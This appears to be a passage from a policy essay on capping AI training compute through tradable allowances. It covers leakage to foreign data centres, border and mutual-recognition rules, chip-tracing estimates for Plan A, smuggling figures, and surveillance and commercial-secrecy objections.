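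If all 11 foreign units switched to training, developers would train 56 units in total, undoing nearly three quarters of the cap's intended 15-unit cut. The last unit of training would be worth (60/56)², or 1.15. Inside the scheme, the rent would be 51/55, or 0.93, and the allowance price would fall from 1.05 to 0.22.

That is an upper limit, because many foreign chips lack the fast connections that a large run needs, and contracts or privacy laws keep some inference where it is. But the example shows that a low allowance price can mean training has moved abroad. The regulator should also watch rents, because leakage would push foreign rents (1.15 in this example) above those inside the scheme.

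Foreign computing capacity can grow over several years. In the model's long run, a developer saves 0.33 on each unit of compute it uses for training abroad, so it gains by moving training there unless computing costs at least a third more. CSIS notes that cloud companies already favour places with cheap power, few obstacles to building and generous incentives.

The rule for rented capacity therefore has to apply from the first day. The simplest rule would require developers based in a member country to hold allowances for their training anywhere in the world. It would not cover a company that moves its headquarters to a non-member country.

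A border rule on models would require any company, foreign or domestic, that sells access to a model inside the scheme to surrender allowances for its training, wherever that took place. This works best when the market is too large for developers to give up, but it misses models that a company uses only internally or sells only elsewhere. A border rule on chips could require foreign buyers to report how they use the chips. Because Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, exporting countries would have considerable leverage over new data centres, but very little over chips already abroad.

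With mutual recognition, countries accept each other's audits, as Christoph suggests, and perhaps each other's allowances. Accepting allowances can loosen a cap, unlike accepting audits. Suppose developers in one country would use 60 units for training without a cap, and the country caps them at 45. If its partner issues 20 more allowances than the partner's developers want, developers in the first country can buy them and use up to 65 units, so the cap no longer binds. Countries should therefore agree on their caps before they link their markets.

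### Plan A's estimate of traceable chips

Developers could also escape the cap by using chips that regulators cannot locate. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI Futures Project thinks investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most of these are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

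A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a forum post from the project, quotes the more detailed estimate, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. On those assumptions, it estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to the post, the team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain.

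Past smuggling suggests that 98.5 per cent may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of these. If the allegations are right, the remaining 360,000 are about 1.6 per cent of the stock, close to the share expected to be missed under Plan A. But people who know that a shipment reached China may still not know which building it is in. On the other hand, Plan A gives investigators access to company records that journalists do not have.

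The difference matters less for an allowance scheme than for Plan A, where the concern is that a secret project could eventually build a dangerous system. In the model with 100 units of hardware, untraced chips would supply 1.5 to 3 units. If they all went into training, they would offset 10 to 20 per cent of the planned cut. Rented foreign capacity could offset several times as much of the cut.

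Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He notes that the project itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The criticism also applies to the tracing estimate, because much of the evidence would be available only while both governments cooperated.

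### Surveillance, secrecy and competitiveness

Critics of Plan A call its chip rules the start of a surveillance state. Replying in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares these rules to American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He estimates that chip companies would go from average regulation to among the most heavily regulated 5 per cent of industries, while ordinary computer users would notice little. A chip expert he consulted gave a wider range, from the 20th to the 95th percentile. Alexander also points out that the US government introduced identity checks for chip buyers and independent testing of chips in January 2026, with hardly any protest.

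The comparison works well for registering chips but less well for monitoring their use, which could reveal a developer's research plans in a way that a pharmacy's records do not. Plan A also proposes chips that either government could eventually stop remotely. Ansari expects many countries to reject such chips because of the power they would give whoever controlled the switch. An allowance scheme can work without remote shutdown, and leaving it out would answer part of the objection.

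Commercial secrecy is a more practical concern, since rivals can learn a good deal from the date and size of a training run. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can report the amount and type of computing without looking at a customer's data or code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts that even a data centre's location or capacity may be sensitive. It suggests sealed meters that record only power use and traffic between chips, or "confidential computing", in which a chip processes data that its operator cannot read. Ansari notes that current versions of confidential computing on AI chips do not work across many chips at once, so they cannot cover a frontier training run. In the first years, developers would have to trust the regulator to keep their figures secret, and the law should punish officials who leak them.

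A country that acts alone may also put its own companies at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American cloud providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. Their answer is to limit the rules to very large customers and persuade other countries to adopt the same ones. This is a good answer for reporting, which costs little compared with a training run, but a weaker one for the cap. An allowance price of $1.13 per chip-hour on top of a $2 rent raises the cost of training by more than half, and a foreign rival outside the scheme pays nothing extra.
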